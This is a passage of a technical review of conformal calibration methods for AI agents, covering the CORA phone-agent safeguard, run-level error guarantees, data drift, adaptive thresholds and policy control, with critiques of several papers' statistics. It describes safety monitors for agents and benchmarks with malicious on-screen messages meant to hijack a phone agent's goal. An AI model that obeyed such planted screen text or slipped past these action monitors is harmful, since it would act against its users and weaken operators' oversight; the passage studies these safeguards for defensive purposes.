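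### A phone agent with a calibrated risk threshold

In April 2026, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, described a safeguard for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. It checks each action before the phone executes it:

1. The agent looks at the screen and proposes an action.
2. A trained model, the Guardian, gives the action a risk score s between 0 and 1.
3. If s is at or below a threshold τ, the phone executes the action.
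4. If not, a second model, the Diagnostician, recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

The Guardian scores both the action and the screen, because on a payment page "Cancel" is harmless but "Confirm Transfer" may not be. It also receives the user's original goal and treats any on-screen text as untrusted, so a malicious pop-up cannot replace the goal.

The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and s ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise. CORA sets τ by the conformal risk control rule for joint error, with harmful actions in place of wrong answers. Feng and colleagues write that setting α to 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of *autonomous* actions on average. But the loss is averaged over all proposed actions, including those the phone never executes, so the 1% limit applies to proposed actions. It allows an average of 10 harmful executions per 1,000 proposed actions. If the phone executes only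 500 of those 1,000 actions, 10 harmful ones make up 2% of the actions it executes.

The gap is small when the phone executes most actions, as it did in a test with 1,075 proposed actions and a 5% target. With the calibrated threshold of 0.952, the phone executed 967 actions, of which 26 were harmful. That is 2.4% of proposed actions and 2.7% of executed ones. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, it would have executed 922 actions, six of them harmful. The looser calibrated threshold therefore added 45 actions, 20 of them harmful. Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold that meets the target, so a lenient target can add considerable harm for very little extra autonomy.

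Another test used the same threshold and the same number of actions, but the harm rate was 5.7%, above the target. This figure may include rejected actions that went ahead after the Diagnostician reviewed them. If so, the review released 36 more actions on balance, and 35 of them were harmful. The guarantee would not cover these, because it limits only the harm from actions that pass the threshold.

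Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark of 150 phone tasks that involve a harmful request, a malicious message on the screen or an easy mistake. The table shows results for four of the eight systems they compared. AutoGLM is the phone agent that CORA supervises.

| System | Harmful and executed, share of all actions | Harmful, share of executed actions | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.3% | 37.5% |
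| AutoGLM | 3.6% | 6.4% | 44.4% |
| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.4% | 22.6% | 47.5% |
| AutoGLM with CORA | 4.4% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

With CORA, AutoGLM executed far more actions. A smaller share of the executed actions were harmful, but harmful actions rose slightly as a share of all actions. This comparison is not very reliable. The third column (harm among executed actions) has the same numerator as the second (harm among all actions) and a smaller denominator, so it should never be lower, but it is lower for three of the eight systems. A judge model labeled the actions for harm, and for two of the three task types it was instructed to call an action safe when the evidence was insufficient, which would tend to understate harm. The tasks also differed from the calibration data by design, so no guarantee applied to them.

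The paper calls the last column the "goal achievement rate", although it measures only how many actions the phone executed. On 20 ordinary tasks with a real test of success, AutoGLM completed six alone and eight with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why step guarantees do not add up

In the opening example, with 50 actions per run and a 1% error rate per action, between 1% and 50% of runs can fail under the same step guarantee, depending on how the errors cluster. If errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

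*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine how often whole runs succeed. Its example is a pair of two-step agents, with one coin flip per run deciding the outcome of both steps. In the first agent, both steps succeed on heads, so half of its runs succeed. In the second, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, so none do. A confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for every step of both agents, but multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, which is wrong for both.

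In practice, errors seem to cluster. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Lin and colleagues found that two models were more likely to get a step right if they had made no mistakes before it. Multiplying the step success rates therefore underestimated how many runs were still error-free. These calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run, but many agents can retry a failed tool call or change their plan.

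The number of steps matters more as agents take on longer tasks. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, so the base risk at that length is about 50%. To keep the error rate at 10% among the tasks it doesn't hand over, even a system with a perfect confidence score would have to hand over at least 44% of all tasks of that length.

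### Splitting the budget or scoring the worst step

The simplest fix is to divide the run's error budget evenly among the steps. With a 5% budget and 50 steps, each step gets 0.1%. This is valid no matter how the errors depend on each other, because a run's failure rate cannot exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates. But a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration cases for each step. With 500 steps, the budget per step falls to 0.01% and the minimum rises to 9,999 cases.

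Ren and colleagues instead give each run a single score. For every step of a calibration run, they compute the nonconformity score of the right option, and the run's score is the highest of these, the one from its worst step. Split conformal prediction on the run scores gives a cut-off q, which the robot applies at every step of a new run. Since

all the right options score at most q exactly when the worst of them does,

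Coverage of 95% for run scores means that in 95% of runs, every prediction set contains the right option. The robot can apply q at the current step without information about later steps.

With this method, 19 calibration runs are enough for a finite cut-off at a 5% budget, whatever the number of steps. The steps within a run can also depend on each other in any way, because the rank argument applies to whole runs. But the robot may still have to ask often, because sets reliable enough to cover a whole run will often contain several options. If errors at 50 steps were independent, covering 95% of runs would take 99.9% coverage at each step, about the same as under the even split.

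A shared cut-off is also awkward when steps differ in difficulty. One hard step can push q up to 0.8, and then every easy step keeps any option with a probability of at least 20%. A developer can reduce this problem by first converting each step's scores to ranks on separate data.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applied the worst-step score to a three-stage text pipeline that finds names, links them to a database and assigns each to one of 18 types. At a 90% target, it reported joint coverage of 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for an even split and 86.5% for separate 90% thresholds. The average set size was the same for all three.

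The theorem is correct, but these figures are weak evidence for it. At a 90% target, with 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, coverage should average at most 90.1%, so the reported 96.4% points to many tied scores or a mismatch between calibration and test data. At an 80% target, coverage was 76.6%, which is below the target. More seriously, the paper describes scores based on the model's preferred answer at each stage, but the theorem requires the score of the right answer. Coverage computed from the preferred answers measures how often the pipeline was confident at every stage, whether or not it was right.

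### Measuring how much errors overlap

The worst-step method needs the scores of every step on the same calibration runs. A company that buys the parts of its agent from different vendors may have only a log of which steps passed and which failed. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied what such a log can prove. For two steps that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability q₁₂,

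run failure rate = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂.

If each of two steps fails in 5% of runs and both fail in 2%, then 8% of runs fail, but splitting the error budget evenly between the steps guarantees only that at most 10% fail.

Li proves that the formula can be safely extended to more steps by subtracting only the overlaps of pairs that link all the steps without forming a loop. For three steps, this means subtracting two of the three overlaps. If the steps always fail together, in 5% of runs, this gives the correct rate of 15% − 10% = 5%, whereas subtracting all three overlaps gives 0. In general, though, data on pairs cannot determine the failure rate of a run with three or more steps. Li constructs two cases in which each step fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time, yet 73% of runs fail in one case and 96% in the other.

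Li's experiments, published in August 2026, used a two-stage security agent. A language model first sorted network traffic into categories such as "normal" or "denial of service", then attributed each attack to one of four variants. Each stage had a budget of 5%. In an early version, failures at the two stages had a correlation of 0.78, but only because the second stage's labels were new names for the first stage's categories. When the second stage had a separate task, the correlation averaged 0.01 on the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 0.58 on RT-IoT2022. Using a different model for the second stage hardly changed the correlation, which suggests that some inputs are hard for every model.

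The table shows bounds on the run failure rate, averaged over six open-weight models and both datasets.

| Method | Run failure rate |
|---|---|
| Even split | at most 10.0% |
| Stages audited separately, overlap ignored | at most 10.6% |
| Stages audited separately, overlap subtracted | at most 9.9% |
| Whole runs audited | at most 8.6% |
| Measured on test data | 7.3% |

Subtracting the measured overlap made the bound 0.6% tighter than the even split, a gain of about 0.06 percentage points. The overlap was small, and the method has to add three margins for chance, one for each stage and one for the overlap. Auditing whole runs requires one margin, on the share of runs in which either stage failed, and its bound was 13.7% tighter than the even split. But with roughly a tenth as many audited cases, the whole-run bound averaged 12.4%, worse than the even split.

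The average also combines two datasets with different results. Auditing whole runs did not beat the even split in five of the six setups on CIC-IDS-2018, but it always did on RT-IoT2022. The main reason on RT-IoT2022 was that each stage missed only about 3.4% of cases instead of the permitted 5%. This explains more than half of the gap between the 10% budget and the measured failure rate, so overlap mattered less.

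Li then applied each first-stage classifier, with its threshold, to the other dataset. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets missed the true category for all 2,000 inputs, even where the model's top-ranked label was right 78% of the time. The models were less confident on the unfamiliar traffic, so 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An agent that abstains on an empty set would have stopped working instead of acting wrongly, and the sudden run of empty sets would have alerted an operator without any labelled data.

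### Asking in the middle of a run

Like several claims about one photo, steps in one run are not independent, because they share a task, a sequence of screens and any earlier mistakes. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a run together when they split their data, so near-copies of calibration steps don't appear in the test set. But the CORA rule still treats steps as exchangeable. A sounder version would compute one loss per run, such as the share of its proposed actions that are both harmful and executed, and let n be the number of runs.

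A recording also cannot show what would have happened if the agent had stopped to ask a question. Suppose an agent booking a trip asks the user about hotel dates at step 10. The answer may change which flights it searches for at step 11, so a risky payment in the recording may never come up, or a different one may. Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never raises the loss. This is true of a recording, where a stricter threshold only blocks more actions, but in a live run an extra question can lead the agent to a mistake it would not otherwise have made.

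Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on runs in which every earlier step was right. As long as each prediction set contains the right option and the person picks it, a new run follows the same course as a calibration run. If a set leaves out the right option, the robot may end up in a situation that doesn't appear in the calibration data, but the run already counts as a failure.

Chatrath and colleagues distinguish two kinds of human oversight for a population of runs. If people review only finished work, a developer can compare review policies by replaying saved runs. If people step in earlier, the developer has to execute or simulate each policy. In both cases, the developer picks the cheapest policy that meets the target, freezes it and tests it on new cases. Besides a correct final answer, success can require citing the right evidence or following a procedure.

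Such a test avoids adding up steps. With a Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.10, 45 independent runs with no failures, or 77 with one failure, are enough to show that fewer than 5% of runs fail, however many steps each run takes. The test has to include the people who will help the agent. Its result applies only to the frozen system, so updates during deployment need other methods.

### Paying for a stronger model

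An agent can also get help from a stronger model instead of from a person. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, November 2025) pairs a cheap model with a costly one. In each round, the cheap model reasons through the question and answers it, and the costly model evaluates that answer and gives its own without writing out any reasoning. This saves money because providers charge more for a model's output than for its input. A small trained network then decides whether to accept one of the answers or run another round, with a limit of four rounds.

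To get a coverage guarantee, the system keeps every decision whose probability reaches a threshold and collects the answers they lead to, up to a maximum of eight. Training lowers the cost while keeping coverage near the target. After training, Si and colleagues freeze the network and set the final threshold on held-out questions, treating each question and all its rounds as one case. On two question-answering benchmarks, the system met its coverage targets at up to 30% lower cost than other cost-saving methods.

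The guarantee counts a question as a success if no sequence of decisions could have produced the right answer. If the two models can find the right answer to only 70% of questions, the other 30% count as successes. A 90% guarantee also allows misses on 10% of all questions, so the collected answers may include the right one for only 60%.

### Stopping runs that are likely to fail

Many agents keep working long after a run has gone wrong. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) trained probes on a model's internal states to predict, after each of the first six rounds, whether the run would fail. If the predicted risk exceeds that round's threshold, the system stops the run. In the first round, the probes were already useful, while signals from the agent's visible behavior were barely better than chance.

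The target here is the share of would-be successful runs that the system allows to finish. As with harmful actions, limits at single steps do not determine the overall figure. Two checks that each pass 98% of these runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of limits on validation data and kept the one that saved the most computation while exceeding the target by at least two percentage points.

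With a 90% target, this cut the amount of generated text by between 25% and 60%, depending on the model and the task. The tasks were a crafting game and a simulated online shop, and the three models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. In the best case, the system kept about 90% of the successes while generating 40% as much text, so using the other 60% for new attempts would give more than twice as many successes for the same amount of text.

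To get a formal guarantee, the developer has to freeze the chosen thresholds and test them on new runs. Certifying a 98% target at 95% confidence takes at least 149 successful runs, and a 99% target takes at least 299, even if the system stops none of them.

None of this limits the share of finished runs that fail. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs would succeed, and the system lets 360 of them finish. If it stops 400 of the 600 runs that would fail, the other 200 finish, and about 36% of the 560 finished runs are failures. Stopping a run early can also cause harm if the agent has already made one of two linked payments.

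### Finding the step that went wrong

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (May 2026) describes methods for locating the decisive error in a failed run. They return an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the error with a chosen probability. In a run of 40 steps, the stretch might be steps 12 to 15. A person then has only four steps to inspect, or the agent can go back to the state before step 12 and try again. But if the error was actually at step 9, the agent restarts with it still in place.

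An agent can go back only if it can undo its actions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. The right time to ask can therefore differ between two runs that are equally likely to fail.

The guarantee applies only to runs already known to have failed, and it assumes that each has a single decisive error. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* suggests handling runs with several errors by bounding the share of errors that the method finds. It also recommends inspecting the calibration set to choose which of its algorithms to use, but the developer should make that choice on runs not used for calibration.

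## Data that drift away from the calibration set

A threshold calibrated in January is based on the questions people asked up to then. By June, the system may have new users and questions on new topics, and a software update may have changed which answers are right. The new questions are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Several methods restore part of it. Some assume a limit on how the data change, while others require the outcome of each new case.

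### Reweighting the calibration cases

The easiest change to repair is *covariate shift*, in which some kinds of question become more common and others rarer, but the right answer to any given question stays the same. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced *weighted conformal prediction* for this. It weights each calibration case by how common such cases are in deployment divided by how common they were in calibration.

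Suppose a company calibrates its support assistant on 1,000 questions, mostly about billing, and then gains many customers with technical problems.

| | Billing | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calibration questions | 80% | 20% |
| Share of deployment questions | 20% | 80% |
| Weight | 0.25 | 4 |
| Calibration scores above the ordinary cut-off | 40 of 800 | 59 of 200 |
| Calibration scores above the weighted cut-off | 8 of 800 | 23 of 200 |

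The ordinary cut-off misses the right answer on 5% of billing questions and 29.5% of technical ones. That averages about 10% in calibration but almost 25% in deployment. The weighted method instead takes the lowest cut-off for which

(weight of calibration scores above it + weight of the new case) / (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary formula. For a new technical question, the weighted cut-off in the table gives (2 + 92 + 4)/1,004, or 9.8%. The higher cut-off makes the prediction sets larger, so the system abstains more. The result is also less stable, because 200 technical questions have most of the total weight, which makes the 1,000 cases equivalent to only about 308 equally weighted ones.

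Reweighting fails for kinds of cases absent from the calibration data. Suppose 10% of deployment questions concern a product launched after calibration. If the system detects that these questions are new, it gives them infinite weight. No finite cut-off then satisfies the formula, so the prediction set contains every candidate and the system correctly abstains. If it doesn't detect them, it could answer all of them wrongly. With a 10% bound on joint error for the other questions, overall joint error could then reach 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%.

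### When the system also has to answer enough questions

Even if the calibration set covers every kind of question, the developer still has to estimate the weights. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study how much this estimation matters when an operator promises that at most a share α of the answers will be wrong and that the system will answer at least a share β of deployment questions. They assume the developer has labelled calibration cases and unlabelled deployment questions.

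They prove that no procedure can reliably certify both promises for every covariate shift, however much data it has, even if the shift can make any question at most a fixed number of times as common. Suppose, for example, that a system gets half of all questions wrong, and nothing about a question reveals whether the system will get it wrong. In deployment, users might stop asking a random half of the questions, which leaves the error rate at 50%, or they might stop asking the half the system gets right, which raises it to 100%. No question becomes more than twice as common in either case. If hardly any question occurs twice, the unlabelled deployment questions look the same in both cases.

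The minimum answer rate causes this impossibility, since a system that may refuse everything can always keep its error low. A certificate becomes possible again if the developer can divide the questions into groups in advance and assume that all questions in a group have the same weight. The number of cases needed still rises steeply as the promised answer rate approaches the highest achievable one, roughly quadrupling each time the gap between them halves.

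In simulations by Liu and colleagues covering 1,024 settings, their method certified both guarantees in 583 settings when given the true weights, but in only eight when it had to estimate them. It never certified a guarantee that did not hold. A weighted conformal method without this joint certification clearly violated the guarantees in 40 settings. Liu and colleagues also tried to certify a question-answering system for a move from the SQuAD dataset to news articles, but their method did not certify it.

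### Bounding the loss of coverage

A developer who cannot estimate the weights but can bound the size of the change gets a weaker guarantee. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most d between calibration and deployment, and the cases are independent, ordinary split conformal prediction still has coverage of at least 1 − α − d. This is because changing the distribution of the new case changes the probability of a miss by at most d.

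This bound applies to any kind of change, including a change in which answers are correct, but it can be very loose. In the support example, the distance is 60 percentage points if only the mix of questions changes. The bound therefore guarantees only 30% coverage, while the actual coverage is about 75%.

In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2023), Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues extend this idea to data that drift gradually. The user chooses weights in advance, typically giving recent cases more. Coverage is then at least

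1 − α − (weighted sum of the distances dᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes if the new case trades places with calibration case i. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between those two cases.

Suppose the distribution moves by 0.01 percentage points with each case, and the calibration set holds the last 1,000 cases. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of up to 10 points of coverage. If each case gets 1% less weight than the one after it, the possible loss falls to 2 points. However, the cut-off becomes less stable, since the weighted set is worth only about 200 cases. The user also has to assume the rate of drift, because no one can tell from unlabelled questions whether the right answers have changed.

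### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed *adaptive conformal inference* in 2021. It assumes nothing about how the data change, but it needs the right answer after every question. It then updates the level that determines the next cut-off:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and makes the next set larger, while a hit raises the level by 0.001 and makes the next set slightly smaller. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

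Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, restate the long-run bound. After T questions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof adds up the updates over T questions, which change the level by a total of γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When it is at 0 or below, the set contains every candidate and cannot miss, so the level rises, and when it is at 1 or above, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Since the total change is limited, the number of misses has to stay close to αT.

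The bound becomes useful only after many questions. With a step size of 0.01, a starting level of 0.10 and 1,000 questions, the bound is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points, so up to 19.1% of the sets could miss. After 10,000 questions, the gap is at most 0.91 points. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets change size more abruptly.

The long-run average can also hide bursts of errors. Suppose 800 easy questions in a row produce only hits, which raises the level from 0.10 to 0.90 and makes the sets very small. Then a software update makes the old answers wrong. The next 100 sets could all miss before the level reaches 0. The share of misses over all 900 questions would be 11%, close to the target, even though every one of those 100 sets after the update missed.

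Average coverage also does not guarantee useful sets. Qiao and colleagues note that the bound holds even if many of the sets are empty or contain every candidate. For example, a method that returned every candidate nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise would have exactly 90% coverage, but it would never answer a question under the single-candidate rule.

### Tests that hold at every moment

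A hospital that has promised at most 5% errors among its assistant's answers may not be able to excuse a bad week with a good year. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, aim for a bound that holds after every question. They use the betting test from fixed calibration sets, but keep it running during deployment:

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance and give each an imaginary gambler with 1 unit of wealth.
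2. When the model answers a question, show the answer if its confidence reaches the loosest threshold that has passed so far. If none has passed, abstain.
3. Have a program check the answer, whether or not the user saw it.
4. For every threshold that the answer's confidence reaches, update the gambler's wealth with the same formula as before. The size of each bet depends only on earlier results.
5. Pass a threshold once its gambler's wealth is high enough. In the experiments, which used 15 thresholds and δ = 0.10, a Bonferroni correction raises the required wealth from 10 to 150.

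If a threshold's error rate stays at or above α, its gambler's wealth has at most a 1 in 150 chance of *ever* reaching 150. The operator can therefore check the results after each question without weakening the test, and the questions don't have to be exchangeable. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error rate among the answers given so far never exceeds α plus a margin. The margin is wide at first and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers.

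Besides the betting argument, the theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that loosening the threshold never lowers the error rate among answers. The second is that a threshold that has become safe stays safe, or that its error rate rises by no more than an allowance that the user adds to the bound. The second assumption is hard to meet when the data drift. In the basic version, a threshold that has passed stays in use permanently, even if a later software update doubles its error rate. Another version discards all results at preset times and starts again, which takes about 100 to 400 questions each time, and it still assumes limited drift between restarts.

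Khosravi and Huo first tested the method on eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, using small specialized models. None of the 480 runs exceeded its target, although the count excludes each run's first 500 answers. At the targets they highlighted, the system answered between 29% and 72% of questions. But these runs went through the same test questions 30 times in random order, so the data did not drift.

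A harder test used 16 settings from a medical and a mathematics benchmark, each run ten times. Most settings put the questions in an unfavorable order, such as easy ones first.

| Method | Runs that exceeded the target | Settings with no answers at all |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 |
| Weighted method of Barber and colleagues | 99 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
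| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 |
| Answering everything | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 |

According to the paper's abstract, only the new method met the target and kept answering in every setting, but it gave no answers in nine of these 16. Drift may not be the main reason. Eight of the settings used the medical benchmark with a target of 5% or 10%, and at those targets the method answered nothing even when the questions came in random order. The comparison also puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because that method limits the average rate of misses over the long run, not the error rate among answers at each moment.

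### A threshold moved to another dataset

Kotte tested a more abrupt change by calibrating thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. The data changed from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia for models that extract names, and from trivia to search queries for models that answer questions. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset pair. In the other two, the system gave almost no answers.

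The new data were much harder, with base risks between 40% and 84%. Even with a perfect confidence score, the models would have had to abstain on 33% to 82% of cases. Some thresholds may also have lacked a guarantee on the two original datasets, since one of Kotte's tables lists no passing threshold for the Qwen models on either one at this target.

Kotte reports that an adaptive threshold did no better and also failed in 14 of 16 cases, at every one of seven step sizes. But the update in the paper has the wrong sign:

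λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − wrongₜ),

where wrongₜ is the loss if the system answered and 0 if it abstained. The system answers when its confidence reaches λ. A wrong answer should therefore raise λ, but this formula lowers it, so each mistake makes the system less cautious. The appendix does not correct the error. It repeats the formula in the algorithm and in a theorem that calls it "the implemented update".

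The results suggest that the experiments did use this incorrect sign. An update that loosens the threshold after errors and tightens it otherwise tends to push the system toward answering everything or nothing. In eight of the 16 cases, the system abstained on at most 10% of inputs, and in five it abstained on at least 75%. On social media posts, the smallest Qwen model abstained on only 1% of inputs and was wrong on 53% of its answers. With the correct sign, so many errors should have quickly tightened the threshold.

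The adaptive result is therefore not a fair test of Gibbs and Candès's method. The error does not affect the result for fixed thresholds, but it casts doubt on a more favorable finding, that the adaptive threshold cut violations from 15 of 25 set-ups to one when the data changed gradually. A threshold that rises whenever errors are rare can avoid violations by making the system stop answering.

Even with the correct sign, the update would not have met Kotte's target, because it controls joint error, while the target limits error among answers.

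Kotte also describes a monitor that tracks every threshold and receives the outcome of every case, including abstentions. It met the target in all 16 transfers. Its reported answer rates of 65% to 97% come from easier tests in which the target was achievable.

Kotte argues that a guarantee under drift depends on the system knowing every outcome. The proof considers a system that sees outcomes only for the answers it gives, and an adversary who waits for the first answer and makes it wrong. But the same adversary also defeats a system that learns every outcome, because that system must also decide whether to answer before it sees the result. Past results can support a guarantee for future answers only if there is some limit on how the data change, such as the one Khosravi and Huo assume.

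### No outcome after an abstention

In many deployments, it is unrealistic to observe every outcome. When a system abstains, the user may look elsewhere, and nobody finds out whether the withheld answer was right. Outcomes for the answers a system gives are enough to show that its threshold has become too loose. But outcomes from cases below the threshold are needed to show that it can safely answer more.

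Khosravi and Huo's method remains valid if the program checks only the answers that users see, but thresholds looser than the current one then get no new evidence, so they cannot pass. If no threshold has passed yet, the system gives no answers and therefore collects no evidence, so it needs earlier labelled cases to start.

The system's own rule also determines which outcomes are recorded. Qiao and colleagues study this problem in systems that choose one of several actions, such as which item to recommend, and record only that action's outcome. Adaptive conformal inference can then have the right average coverage on the recorded outcomes, while its coverage is far from the target for actions that the system rarely takes. In one simulation, the system's probability of choosing its least likely action could be as low as 0.1%. For the worst-covered action, prediction sets with a 90% target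 contained only about 42% of the outcomes that would have followed if the system had always chosen that action.

Dividing each recorded miss by the probability that the system would choose that action corrects for the misses that went unrecorded. For example, a miss on an action with a 5% chance of being chosen counts as 20 misses. The estimated miss rate is then right on average, provided every action has a known probability above zero. Estimates are noisier for rarer actions.

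The same idea works for a system that abstains if someone labels a random sample of the withheld answers. Suppose the system abstains on 400 of 1,000 questions and an expert checks a random 20 (5%) of the withheld answers. If eight of the 20 are wrong, the estimate is 160 wrong answers among the 400, with a standard error of about 44. Checking only the cases that looked interesting would not allow such an estimate, because each case's chance of selection would be unknown.

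Khosravi and Huo tested random checks on a set of 200 mathematics problems, with a 40% error target. The first threshold passed after an average of 70 questions when the program checked every answer, and 705 when it checked a random tenth. Random checks therefore save labels, but the system takes longer to start answering. The error rate exceeded the target at some point in six of 20 runs with random checks, compared with one of 20 with full checking. The final error rate was below the target on average in both cases.

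### Abstaining on inputs that don't belong

Drift can also consist of unusual inputs mixed in with ordinary ones. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream in which ordinary cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of other cases. The system answers yes or no, or abstains. A wrong answer counts as an error, and so does abstaining on an ordinary case, but abstaining on an inserted case does not.

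Earlier methods could keep both wrong answers and needless abstentions rare, but they generally required knowing the distribution of ordinary cases. Yu and Blanchard's method doesn't. For a stream of T cases, it can limit each kind of error to T^(3/4), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Their shares of the stream therefore approach zero as it gets longer, even if half of the cases are insertions. The user can trade one kind of error for the other, but no method can make both very small on every stream. For some streams of a million cases, any system will average at least 31 wrong answers or at least 500 needless abstentions.

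This is not a conformal guarantee, because the user cannot choose an error rate or a confidence level. It also holds only if one fixed rule of limited complexity gives the right answer for every case, including the inserted ones. If the adversary can react to the system's earlier decisions, the rule needs further structure, which linear classifiers have.

The system can learn from so little because the rule is fixed. Each label eliminates some possible rules, and if all the remaining rules agree on an input, the answer is certain however unusual the input is. The theory therefore covers new users and new topics, but not a software update that changes the right answer to an old question. A variant of the method achieves nearly the same bounds when the system sees labels only for the cases it answers.

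## Shifts caused by the system itself and by other models

New users and software updates change an AI system's data from outside. An agent can also change its own data, because its decisions determine which situations it meets next.

Suppose a support agent handles each request on either a help page or the customer's account page. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action. The operator calibrates the agent under an old policy, then deploys a new one that opens account pages more often. Under both policies, the agent makes a mistake on 2% of help pages and 20% of account pages.

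| Policy | Help pages | Account pages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
| New | 40% | 60% | 12.8% |

The agent met a 5% target in calibration but misses it in use, even though the customers are the same and it performs no worse on either kind of page. Loosening an abstention threshold can have the same effect, because an agent that stops less often to ask for help gets further into its tasks and reaches states that were rare in the calibration data.

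This shift is easier to correct than outside drift in one respect, because the operator knows the probability of every action under both policies and can reweight the calibration cases without estimating the weights. Here a help page gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and an account page gets 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps, so it can become extreme for long runs. If each of 50 actions is 1.1 times as probable under the new policy, the whole run is 117 times as probable, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate.

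### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a trusted one

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, March 2026) uses these known probabilities to decide how much of a new policy to allow. The method needs a trusted earlier policy whose true error rate, or other bounded loss, is at most α. Developers can train the new policy in any way, but the trusted policy must give some probability to every action the new one might take. A policy that always abstains therefore can't serve as the trusted one, even though it never gives a wrong answer.

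The method works as follows.

1. Run the trusted policy and record its actions and their losses.
2. Choose a cap β. Wherever the new policy makes an action more than β times as probable as the trusted policy does, cut its probability to β times the trusted one. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Weight each recorded case by its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the trusted policy, and compute the average loss. Include one unseen case with the largest possible weight and loss.
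4. Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the trusted one. Raise β until the weighted loss exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
5. In use, draw actions from the new policy and reject some of them at random, so that the remaining actions follow the capped policy.

In the support example, β = 2 leaves the probability of a help page at 0.4 and cuts the probability of an account page from 0.6 to 0.2. After rescaling, the agent opens account pages for a third of requests and has an error rate of 8%. With 1,000 calibration cases that match the old policy's rates exactly, a 5% target gives a β of about 0.75. The agent then opens account pages for 16% of requests, and its true error rate is 4.8%. It accepts every help page it draws but only one account page in eight, and draws again after each rejection.

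The search has to stop at the first failure because the loss can both rise and fall as β increases. Even so, the theorem does not quite guarantee the target. The expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one case replaces another. With α = 0.20, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 24%.

The theorem also requires exact weights. After several updates, computing them requires summing over every order in which the past cases could have occurred, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the theorem does not strictly cover their experiments. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of situations in which the agent chooses an action stays the same. In a multi-step run, where one action leads to the next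 situation, this is plausible only if the whole run counts as a single action.

In one experiment, a model chose which records to label next from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. Some records violated an artificial constraint, and the most informative records were the most likely to violate it. The method kept violations at the 20% target on all three datasets, and in some cases the final model was more accurate than it was without the limit on violations.

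In another test, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. More than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible without control, while control kept the infeasible share near the chosen target. Targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because fewer trials were wasted. A target that permits 60% failures saves laboratory time but would be useless as a safety limit. None of these tests involved an agent that could abstain.

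### High-probability control over repeated updates

The bound in *Conformal Policy Control* holds on average over calibration data, so the risk of the policy an operator deploys may exceed the target. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that aims to keep the chance of this at or below δ at each update. Repeated updates make this difficult because each policy depends on data collected under earlier policies, so the cases are not independent.

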